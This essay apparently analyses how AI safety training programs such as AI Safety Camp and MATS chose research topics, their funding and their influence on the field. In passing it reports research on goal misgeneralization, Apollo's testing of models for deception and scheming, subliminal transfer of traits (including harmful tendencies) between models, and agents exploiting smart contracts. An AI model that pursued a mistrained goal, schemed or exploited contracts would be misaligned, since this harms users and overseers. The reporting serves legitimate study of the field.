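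The first camp took place in Gran Canaria in April 2018. According to Linsefors, 32 people applied and the organisers accepted 25, of whom 21 could come. Participants said which topics they wanted to work on and formed five teams around the most popular ones. The teams prepared online for about six weeks and then spent ten days together. One team worked on how to stop an agent from causing side effects in gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares). Another studied how learning agents behave in Newcomb-like problems. A team of five on irrationality split in two because one of its topics was too small for all five.

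Experts had less influence than the organisers had planned. Many senior researchers were slow to answer emails, and the organisers didn't know whom to ask until the teams had chosen their topics. Some teams did get comments on their proposals.

The plan limited the participants' choices, though. It called for projects that a team could finish quickly, divide among several people and connect closely to recent research. The organisers acknowledged that this favoured incremental work. They suggested looking for ideas in the "future work" sections of safety papers and named DeepMind's paper on gridworlds as a good source. One of the five teams then worked on gridworlds and prepared its code for DeepMind's collection. So a published agenda could influence newcomers even when none of its authors supervised them.

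MIRI gave €3,223 of the €13,614 in donations that Linsefors lists, or about 24%. The four areas were much broader than MIRI's own research, so its funding doesn't seem to have given it much control over the topics.

In later editions, the organisers recruited research leads, who each wrote a project plan and chose their own team. This saved the organisers from judging whether hundreds of applicants suited projects that needed specialist skills. It also moved the choice of topic from the whole group to the leads, so someone who joined a team in 2024 could choose among projects but had less say over their topics than a participant in 2018.

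### How the camp's projects changed

The organisers keep a list of papers, posts and software from past camps. The table sorts 39 of the teams on it by the main thing each produced, counting each team once per edition. Teams that trained, tested or wrote code for learning systems are under experiments, or under interpretability if they mainly studied the inside of a model. Arguments, mathematics and literature reviews are under theory and concepts. The count leaves out individuals' own posts and four teams that were hard to classify.

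| Edition | Theory and concepts | Other experiments | Interpretability | Governance, strategy and surveys | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (two camps) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2021 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2022 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 2023 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

The camp moved unevenly between theory and experiments. In 2021 four of the five teams did experiments, including one that showed how an agent can keep its skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. The next two editions were mostly theoretical and conceptual. The 2023 teams wrote about the limits of controlling AI, the neuroscience of human values, and agents that don't maximise their goals too hard.

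These numbers are small and cover only teams that had output to present. The 2024 edition had 26 projects, so if the other 16 included none about interpretability, the topic's share was only 4 of 26, about 15%. The 2022 edition is also a poor example of a camp without mentors, because established researchers proposed many of its projects and Beth Barnes, who was about to mentor at MATS, advised a team that surveyed people about how to resolve moral disagreements.

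At MATS, seven of the eight papers listed for winter 2022–23 reported experiments, while six of the camp's eight teams in 2023 did conceptual work. Part of the difference arises because the camp's list includes forum posts and MATS's doesn't. But the gap is large enough to suggest that newcomers without senior mentors stayed with theory longer.

Interpretability then became popular in both programs at about the same time. It was the largest area at MATS in winter 2023–24 and among the camp's 2024 teams. Mentors' availability can't fully explain its rise, because the camp's leads chose it without a mentor like Neel Nanda offering them a place. They could still use public exercises and software by Nanda and others.

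The 2026 proposals described earlier are consistent with the camp's shift towards current AI systems, but they are only examples, so they don't show how much theoretical work remained.

### The funding dispute

The camp had received grants funded by FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. After FTX collapsed, the organisers set aside $255,000 in case its creditors demanded the money back. They stopped paying three staff, and one left. Linsefors and her fellow organiser Remmelt Ellen ran the ninth edition as volunteers. In January 2024, they warned that they wouldn't run a tenth without funding (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*).

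One potential funder was the Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants for work on risks to humanity's future. Oliver Habryka had assessed the camp for the fund and explained in the discussion that he had recommended against a grant. He had looked at the research leads and their teams for the 2023 edition, and almost none of their directions excited him. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few. He still thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps, but the quality of the leads seemed much worse to him than before, and the camp now depended on them more.

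Linsefors replied that the camp shouldn't try to be a second MATS. MATS recruits mentors from a small pool of well-known researchers and has to use their time carefully. She argued that after MATS has made its selections, there are still dozens of people who could supervise and hundreds worth supervising. The organisers said, "We are not competing with other programs for scarce mentor time." The camp instead looked for unknown leads and gave them people to help with their projects.

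Linsefors took seriously the risk that inexperienced leads would waste their teams' time, but she replied that leading a project is easier than giving general mentorship. The organisers required leads to write a plan and take part in the work, and helped them improve the plan. Applicants could read the plan and decide whether to join.

The organisers also differed from Habryka on how to choose research. Linsefors thought the solution to alignment might well be something nobody had considered yet, so she avoided choosing projects from the top down. She accepted a project if it had a reasonable plan, consistent assumptions and no large risk of harm, and if its lead could explain how it might reduce AI risk. For the 2024 edition she rejected about a fifth of the proposals in her area. Ellen, who thinks artificial general intelligence cannot be made safe, ran a separate area for projects aimed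 at stopping its development, and rejected about a third. Both said they would have examined the plans more closely if they had been paid for the time.

Several alumni defended the camp. One, who worked at Apollo Research and had given the camp €5,000, thought they might never have entered the field without the 2022 edition. They also believed that four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended a camp. A critic pointed out that nearly all the papers on the camp's fundraising page dated from 2021 or earlier. The organisers answered that the program existed to train people and that its alumni had published much more since.

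These replies don't fully answer Habryka. The strongest testimony came from people who attended in 2022, when established mentors had proposed projects, and he doubted the people who led later projects. The alumnus at Apollo thought the 2024 projects were no worse on average than those from 2022, but acknowledged looking at them only very briefly. Arb Research estimated that producing one new AI safety researcher through the camp cost about $12,000 to $30,000. However, the camp had commissioned this evaluation, and Habryka thought evaluators rarely publish strong criticism of a client. The evaluation also measured careers, while Habryka objected mainly to the research.

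Some of the camp's trouble raising money may have had little to do with its topics. *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising (FBB #2)* tried to take a donor's view of the camp, and one commenter argued that donors' real doubts were about the organisers personally. Ellen had publicly criticised Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, for supporting AI companies, and he thought this might have hurt the camp.

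### What happened to the camp

The camp raised just enough for a minimal tenth edition. A year after the first appeal, Remmelt (2025) asked for money again in *We don't want to post again*. In the discussion, Linsefors calculated that payments to participants would make up 76% of the cost of a fully funded edition. The organisers could therefore cut costs a lot without cancelling any projects, though people who needed the money might not be able to take part.

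AI Safety Camp planned to host 40 projects and support more than 150 people in its eleventh edition. Linsefors took a break from organising but stayed on as an adviser. According to the camp's fundraising page, one area, under Ellen, still covered stopping or pausing AI, and another combined conceptual and technical research.

So the camp continued the work that Habryka found unpromising. The lack of money mostly reduced the organisers' pay and the help they could give teams. More money might have changed the mix of projects, since Ellen and Linsefors had said funding would let them expand from four projects on restricting AI companies to 15. They also offered to earmark donations for whatever a donor wanted. The Long-Term Future Fund is now closing, and EA Funds, which hosted it, has started a new fund mainly for technical safety and governance.

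### Funders at MATS

MATS was more open to its funders' views. After the summer 2023 program, a reader worried that it had too many projects with quick, visible results and too few on speculative or neglected agendas. Ryan Kidd answered that MATS mainly supported research on systems like today's, which it thought often had the highest expected value. But he said that its choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". He added that MATS largely agreed with those preferences but was looking for other donors to support more speculative work.

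That is a direct admission of influence, but Kidd didn't say how many mentors it affected. MATS said in the same discussion that it had turned away only about two people who offered to mentor, so funders' preferences can't have excluded many willing mentors at that stage. They could still have affected whom MATS approached, who applied, or how many participants each mentor received.

Funders most clearly influenced the number of participants. In its account of winter 2023–24, MATS said that its funding depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for that program's mentors. A research area with mentors funders admired could therefore help the whole program grow. Money was short that winter, and MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour to pay for about 18 more people.

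Funders also affected who continued after the ten-week program. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 people who applied for the extension that winter, after considering their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and whether they had won outside funding. It treated a grant, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, as an independent assessment of the research. A Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker also ran a workshop on how the fund made decisions, and many participants reused parts of their research plans in applications to it. Participants who needed such a grant had good reason to choose projects that grantmakers would understand and like.

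Short grants may also discourage slow research. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd agreed with a critic that participants shouldn't feel pressured to write highly competitive applications so early in their careers. He wanted funding that would let some of them explore for one or two years without a six-month deadline. This would particularly help people in agent foundations, who rarely have results after a few months.

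MATS later set up a panel of advisers that included people from grantmaking organisations. In its comparison with peer review, MATS likened its staff and main funders to a journal's editors. Its donors in 2024 included Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Foresight Institute. Having several donors made MATS less dependent on any one funder's taste, although donors with similar views could still push it in the same direction.

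Ellen made a stronger accusation. He said he had heard that another training organisation, which he didn't name, could get a grant only by choosing research areas that Open Philanthropy's staff liked. He said he and Linsefors weren't willing to do that.

Funders have also supported unfashionable research. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI's work in 2016 despite having a low opinion of that work. Kidd, who also distributes money for the funding platform Manifund, gave PIBBSS $25,000. He thought some of the basic research PIBBSS supports had a low chance of success but might be critical if alignment turned out to be especially hard.

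### What applicants wanted

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 878 completed applications for winter 2024–25 and 2,210 for summer 2026. About one in 18 of the summer applicants received an offer. With so many applicants, MATS could fill almost any technical area it wanted, so a cohort's interests are a poor guide to what newcomers want to study.

The scoring for the Empirical track shows how selection favours some backgrounds. That summer, MATS used a language model to help score applicants with the formula

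total = 0.50*R* + 0.35*T* + 0.15*S*,

where *R* is research skill, *T* is technical execution and *S* is soft skills. Machine learning engineering made up half of *T*, general software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Mathematics therefore accounted for 0.35 × 0.20, or 7%, of the total.

MATS also multiplied *R* by 1 if an applicant's experience directly matched the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.6 if it was distant. If two applicants score 80 on everything, the one with directly relevant experience gets a total of 80, while the one from a distant field gets 0.50 × 48 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.15 × 80 = 64. This is a reasonable way to find people who can start quickly, but it means successful applicants have often already done the kind of research the streams offer.

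Some participants arrive without firm interests, and the program influences them more than they influence it. Kidd described a common attitude among participants, which was to try something that "a decent number of apparent experts consider worthwhile" while learning about other areas from peers. He thought this was a good way to use MATS.

John Wentworth, the theorist who thinks researchers drift towards easy problems, also told Kidd that stronger researchers tend to choose agent foundations over easier subjects such as oversight, control and evaluations. He based this mainly on his impression of the people he met and the talks he saw.

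Kidd disagreed that leading research on control or evaluations was easier. He attributed the difference in interest and funding more to people's views about AI and to how clearly the problems were defined. He also reported that many MATS applicants got the highest possible scores on its coding and general aptitude tests. Those scores count against the idea that MATS attracts mediocre people, but they don't explain why able people choose one subject over another. Wentworth pointed out that tests with a low ceiling don't distinguish well among the best candidates.

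### The careers survey

When MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 participants about which exhibitors they wanted at a careers fair, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI came first. Only 23 of the 63 participants answered, and some might have wanted to meet a famous company out of curiosity rather than to work there. But the pattern was similar for the previous summer's fair.

The AI policy worker who had criticised MATS's balance of subjects found the result worrying, and suspected that most participants would have a better chance of reducing AI risk at other employers, such as the government institutes. Kidd replied, much as Nanda did, that the companies had leading teams in the subjects most participants wanted to keep working on.

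The critic thought the influence probably ran both ways. People want to work for AI companies because they like the research there, but they may also choose that research because they want the jobs. Kidd had already accepted that participants might want to continue their research only because MATS had selected strongly for that wish.

Another commenter traced the influence back to funders, saying they had increasingly paid for the kind of research that AI companies can do. If so, newcomers would have found the same subjects whether they looked for a grant, a mentor or a job, without any single group having to impose them.

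Kidd didn't think that money and status were the main motives. Mentors had rated their participants' commitment to reducing AI risk at a median of 8 out of 10. The critic's side objected that many of these mentors worked for AI companies, so they might not see a wish to join one as a warning sign. Kidd replied that 63% of participants rated 5 or lower had a mentor at one of the companies, compared with 27% of those rated 6 or higher. Company mentors may have been stricter judges, or they may have had more participants with mixed motives. Kidd thought both were probably true, while his opponent thought the second was much more likely.

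An interest in AI companies did not rule out other employers either. Kidd later reported that 87% of MATS alumni were interested in working at a government AI safety or security institute. When MATS advertised its winter 2025–26 program, it counted more than 200 alumni at employers including the three companies, the British institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research.

MATS tries to meet employers' needs. Writing for MATS about 31 interviews from early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues explained that the program follows changes in the field so that it keeps supplying what safety teams need. The interviews came too late to explain the original move to experiments, but they could have reinforced it.

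Companies influenced the content more directly through mentors. Kidd also said that 85% of participants had ratings of 6 or higher. Combined with his breakdown, this means that about 32% of the rated participants (0.85 × 27% + 0.15 × 63%) had a mentor who worked at one of the AI companies. Staff at a possible future employer had therefore influenced the choice of project for nearly a third of these participants before the careers fair took place.

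## Did programs follow the field's agendas or set them?

Programs mostly followed agendas that established researchers had already set. Newcomers who influenced the field usually did so by developing a mentor's idea or by founding an organisation in an existing area. The clearest exception is developmental interpretability, which a MATS participant helped start although his mentor worked on something else.

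### How long programs took

Any date for the start of a research area is partly arbitrary, so the table gives an earlier and a later marker for each. An area has a "large share" once it makes up at least a quarter of some program's participants, projects or teaching. The last two columns show the years from each marker until the area first had a large share.

| Area | Earlier marker | Later marker | First program | First large share | Lag, earlier marker | Lag, later marker |
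|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | MIRI's agenda, 2014 | Logical induction, 2016 | MIRI, 2015 | MIRI, 2015 | 1 | −1 |
| Experiments on trained models | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | *Unsolved Problems*, 2021 | AI Safety Camp, 2018 | ML Safety Scholars, 2022 | 6 | 1 |
| Interpretability | Feature visualisation, 2017 | Transformer circuits, 2021 | AI Safety Camp, 2018 | ARENA and MATS, 2023 | 6 | 2 |
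| Evaluations | ARC's evaluations team, 2022 | Paper on testing for extreme risks, 2023 | MATS, 2022 | MATS, 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| Oversight and control | Debate paper, 2018 | Redwood's control paper, 2023 | AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2021 | MATS, 2024 | 6 | 1 |
| Governance | GovAI's agenda, 2018 | Paper on regulating frontier AI, 2023 | GovAI, 2019 | GovAI, 2019 | 1 | −4 |

The average lag is three and a half years when measured from the earlier markers and roughly zero when measured from the later ones. A negative lag alone doesn't show that a program led the field. For example, the publication of a well-known paper on regulation in 2023 doesn't mean that GovAI was four years ahead.

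The length of the lag also depends on which programs are counted. AI Safety Camp's account of its 2021 edition describes six teams with 23 members in total. Two of those teams, with nine members between them, studied the insides of neural networks. If a camp that small counts, interpretability's lag, measured from 2017, falls from six years to four.

Using the earlier markers, programs lagged the agendas by one year in agent foundations, evaluations and governance, where people behind the agenda also ran the program or mentored in it. The lag was six years in the other three areas, where other people had to take up the agenda. But part of the six-year lag was due to a lack of programs. MATS began in 2021, and few earlier programs could have put dozens of people into any area. The dates therefore weakly support the view that programs followed the field.

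### MATS compared with the whole field

If MATS simply followed the field, its mix of research topics should resemble the field's. Two surveys allow a rough comparison. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists papers and posts from the year to November 2025 under dozens of research agendas. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the number of full-time staff at each safety organisation and assigns each organisation to one category.

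The table leaves out governance, which Arb Research doesn't cover. It also leaves out organisations that McAleese marks as closed. It groups Arb Research's entries to match MATS's tracks as closely as possible, so "agency" includes theory and research on groups of AI systems, and "oversight and control" includes debate and the monitoring of models' written reasoning.

| Area | MATS participants, winter 2024–25 | Field's listed outputs, 2025 | Field's staff, 2025 |
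|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 26% | 26% | 20% |
| Evaluations | 25% | 24% | 17% |
| Oversight and control | 35% | 10% | 2% |
| Agency | 14% | 16% | 4% |
| Everything else | None | 24% | 57% |

MATS's shares of interpretability and evaluations almost exactly matched the field's, but its share of oversight and control was over three times the field's. The 2% figure for staff in oversight and control is certainly too low, because McAleese put nearly half of the active staff into two broad categories, miscellaneous research and language models, and some of those people must work on oversight. He also counted all 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability, although the company has teams for control and for testing alignment. If those 40 belonged elsewhere, interpretability's share of staff would fall to about 14%.

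The output counts also have problems. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and listed some papers under several agendas. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* complained that the three titles the review listed for the company AE Studio appeared to be made up by a language model. Errors like these could change a share by a few percentage points, but they probably don't explain the gap between 35% and 10%.

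Ryan Kidd of MATS might not see a gap. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he compares MATS to an index fund because it supports work based on many theories of how to reduce risk. He also thinks that most of the field's money and people now support one strategy, which is to build AI systems that are safe enough to do alignment research and supervise them while they do it. On that view, a large share for oversight and control does follow the field's priorities. Published outputs may understate how much work goes into this strategy if much of it happens inside companies.

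The order of events also suggests that MATS followed the field into control. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) reported that a turn towards control noted the year before seemed to have continued. At MATS, the share of oversight and control nearly doubled between winter 2023–24 and the following winter.

In interpretability, though, MATS moved in the opposite direction from the field. Arb Research estimated in its reviews that 10 to 50 people were working on sparse autoencoders in 2024 and 50 to 100 in 2025. Over roughly the same period, MATS was deliberately reducing interpretability's share of its program, so it was not only copying the field's priorities.

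A much smaller share of people worked on governance at MATS than in the field as a whole. McAleese estimated that about 500 of the 1,100 people in AI safety, or 45%, did non-technical work, compared with 8 of MATS's 77 participants, or 10%. He probably overcounted the non-technical workers. He counted 25 people at one Cambridge centre, but a researcher there thought only about a quarter of the centre was relevant to the governance of very advanced AI. Even if only 250 people did non-technical work, they would make up 29% of a field of 850. At ERA, by contrast, most fellows work on governance.

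The programs also did little "iterative alignment", the work companies do most. It means adjusting a model's behaviour by training on its outputs. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on it in some sense, mainly in the teams that finish training commercial models. MATS had no track for it. Companies already pay people to do this work, so newcomers can learn it in an ordinary job.

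MATS may have done more good in areas that companies neglected. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found few or no company papers on three subjects and predicted that companies would continue to have little incentive to study them. MATS participants worked on at least two of these, safety among multiple AI systems and model organisms. However, one respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey was about to join an Anthropic team that built model organisms, so at least one company already wanted people for that work.

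### The agent that ignored the coin

We need to look at particular projects to tell whether newcomers had an idea before their mentors or anyone else in the field, because shares can't show that.

In 2021, an AI Safety Camp team studied what it called objective robustness failures, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The team's members were Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through obstacles and earns its reward by collecting a coin at the end of the level.

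On the training levels, "collect the coin" and "run to the end" lead to the same behaviour and the same reward, so the agent cannot learn which goal its designers meant, however much it trains on them. When the team moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues had raised this worry in 2019, before the experiment. They argued that a trained system might develop a goal of its own that matched the intended one only during training. They were mainly concerned with systems that search internally for ways to achieve a goal. The camp team's broader definition covered any competent agent with the wrong goal, which made the problem much easier to demonstrate.

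A workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the team's paper. The main conference published a later version in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco was the first author, and the co-authors included Koch, Pfau and Lee Sharkey, a member of another team at the same camp. DeepMind researchers published their own paper on goal misgeneralization later that year. Arb Research now treats goal misgeneralization as a standard problem that an alignment agenda might help solve.

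This is good evidence that newcomers led the field in one respect. They produced a simple, reproducible example of an existing concern and helped establish the term people now use. The camp named research mentors for two of its other teams but none for this one. However, Langosco joined from outside the camp, which makes it less purely a beginners' project.

### Steering a model

Alex Turner's MATS stream then used an agent from the 2022 paper. The agent had learned to find cheese in a maze, and in training the cheese was always near the top right corner. In early 2023, Turner and his collaborators recorded the network's internal activity on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it. When they subtracted the difference from the network's activity as the agent ran, it behaved much as if the cheese weren't there.

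They soon did something similar with a language model. If **h** is the model's activity at some layer, they replaced it with

**h** + *c*(**h**<sub>love</sub> − **h**<sub>hate</sub>),

where the last two terms are the activity produced by the words "Love" and "Hate", and *c* sets the strength of the change. The text became more affectionate without any further training. This is activation engineering, one of the agendas that MATS says its participants helped to develop.

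Turner's MATS stream did much to turn steering into a research agenda, but it didn't invent the technique. Other researchers had published steering vectors for language models in 2022. MATS participants did much of the stream's work, but Turner led it, and it grew out of his own theory of how trained systems come to have values.

The next step, Nina Panickssery's paper on steering Llama 2, came from a different stream. MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* credits the paper to Hubinger's mentorship in summer 2023, although Turner was a co-author. Panickssery's method averages the difference over many pairs of examples instead of using a single pair of words. The paper won an award at a major language-processing conference. Panickssery joined Anthropic and later mentored at MATS and SPAR.

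Arb Research estimated that 20 to 100 people were working on activation engineering by 2025, and it listed 15 outputs from that year. Some of the adoption came through people who already believed in the idea. Turner, for instance, was the first author of a Google DeepMind report on steering Gemini models. It is therefore hard to tell how much the idea spread to new people and how much its existing supporters moved to new places, but programs contributed to both.

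### Sparse autoencoders

The case for supplying people is stronger for sparse autoencoders. They address superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts, each represented by an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120° apart. If only the first concept is present, the activity is (1, 0). Measured along either of the other arrows, this activity is cos 120° = −0.5, so a rule that ignores negative values recovers only the first concept. The scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once, but each neuron responds to several concepts, which makes neurons confusing to examine one at a time. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find the arrows.

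In a September 2023 paper, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and Sharkey showed that this worked on real language models. In an automated test, their features were easier to interpret than those from other methods. The researchers could also locate more precisely which features mattered when a model identified who had received an object in a sentence. MATS presents the paper on its website as research by its participants.

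Sharkey already had the idea and had published early results in December 2022, mostly from small artificial datasets, with Dan Braun and another colleague. Sharkey and Braun had been on the same camp team in 2021, which tried to visualise what the neurons of a game-playing agent respond to. The camp had helped bring together two people who later set the direction for others, but the participants in 2023 were carrying out a mentor's plan.

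Anthropic published similar results from a small language model a few weeks after the 2023 paper, so its researchers must have started independently. Without MATS, the field would almost certainly still have had sparse autoencoders by the end of that year, but it might have had fewer people outside the companies who could use them. The area grew to perhaps 100 people by 2025, but this doesn't prove that the work merited so many, since Google DeepMind had given the method a lower priority that March.

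### Organisations that alumni founded

Marius Hobbhahn credits MATS for Apollo Research's existence. He explains that founders have to know and trust each other, and that MATS let them see one another's work for months before anyone had to commit. His account suggests that MATS helped by bringing the founders together rather than by setting Apollo's research agenda. His own research supports that reading, since he worked on mechanistic interpretability under Hubinger in winter 2022–23, whereas Apollo tests models for deception.

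Neither Apollo's subject nor its method was new, since Hubinger was already worried about deception and ARC was already evaluating models. But Apollo added a lot of capacity. McAleese counts 19 people there, about a fifth of the staff at the three organisations he classes under evaluations. OpenAI has since worked with Apollo on training models not to scheme. Apollo also has a stream in MATS's winter 2027 program, so an organisation that MATS helped create now chooses research topics for newcomers.

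Jesse Hoogland came closer to inventing an agenda. He was in Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI when he became interested in how structure forms in a model during training. He helped organise two conferences that produced the agenda for developmental interpretability, then co-founded Timaeus to pursue it. By winter 2023–24 he was one of MATS's new mentors.

The agenda relies on singular learning theory, an existing branch of mathematical statistics, and on mathematicians already familiar with it. But it wasn't Hubinger's agenda, and no large safety organisation was pursuing it. In the alumni survey, the respondent who reported founding Timaeus thought something similar would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS sped it up by more than a year. Arb Research estimates that only 10 to 50 people work in the area.

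The survey as a whole is weaker evidence. MATS heard from 72 alumni, or 46% of those from its first four programs, and people who had benefited may have been more likely to reply. In the survey, 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but that could include many people who weren't sure. Only 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months.

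### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic announced its own program in late 2024, planning for 10 to 15 fellows to do six months of full-time safety research under company mentors. Like MIRI's 2015 summer program, it combines an employer, an agenda and mentors. It also overlaps with MATS. In a joint project, Winnie Xiao and colleagues tested whether AI agents could exploit smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The agents found two previously unknown flaws in 2,849 recent contracts. Exploiting them would have earned $3,694, and running GPT-5, one of the models, cost $3,476.

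The fellows' best-known result is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues published in July 2025. They told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. A tendency to give harmful answers could spread in the same way. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models were built from different base models.

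A short argument shows why shared origins matter. Suppose both models start with the same adjustable numbers, and a small change **u** turns one of them into the teacher. The student learns to copy the teacher's output on some input. To a first approximation, the two outputs differ by *J***u**, where the matrix *J* describes how the output on that input responds to each adjustable number. The student's training step is then proportional to *J*<sup>T</sup>*J***u**, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

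**u** · (*J*<sup>T</sup>*J***u**) = |*J***u**|<sup>2</sup> ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. A student that started elsewhere has a different *J*, so the argument does not apply.

Cloud and Le were both fellows and shared first authorship, which is good evidence that participants did most of the work but doesn't settle who suggested the experiment. The senior co-authors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, whose group had shown earlier that year that training a model on one narrow bad habit can make it misbehave much more widely. The mentors were therefore already studying how traits spread through training, but the result was new and surprised many researchers. Arb Research listed the paper under three agendas within months, so people noticed it quickly, but the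 listings don't show how many changed their research because of it.
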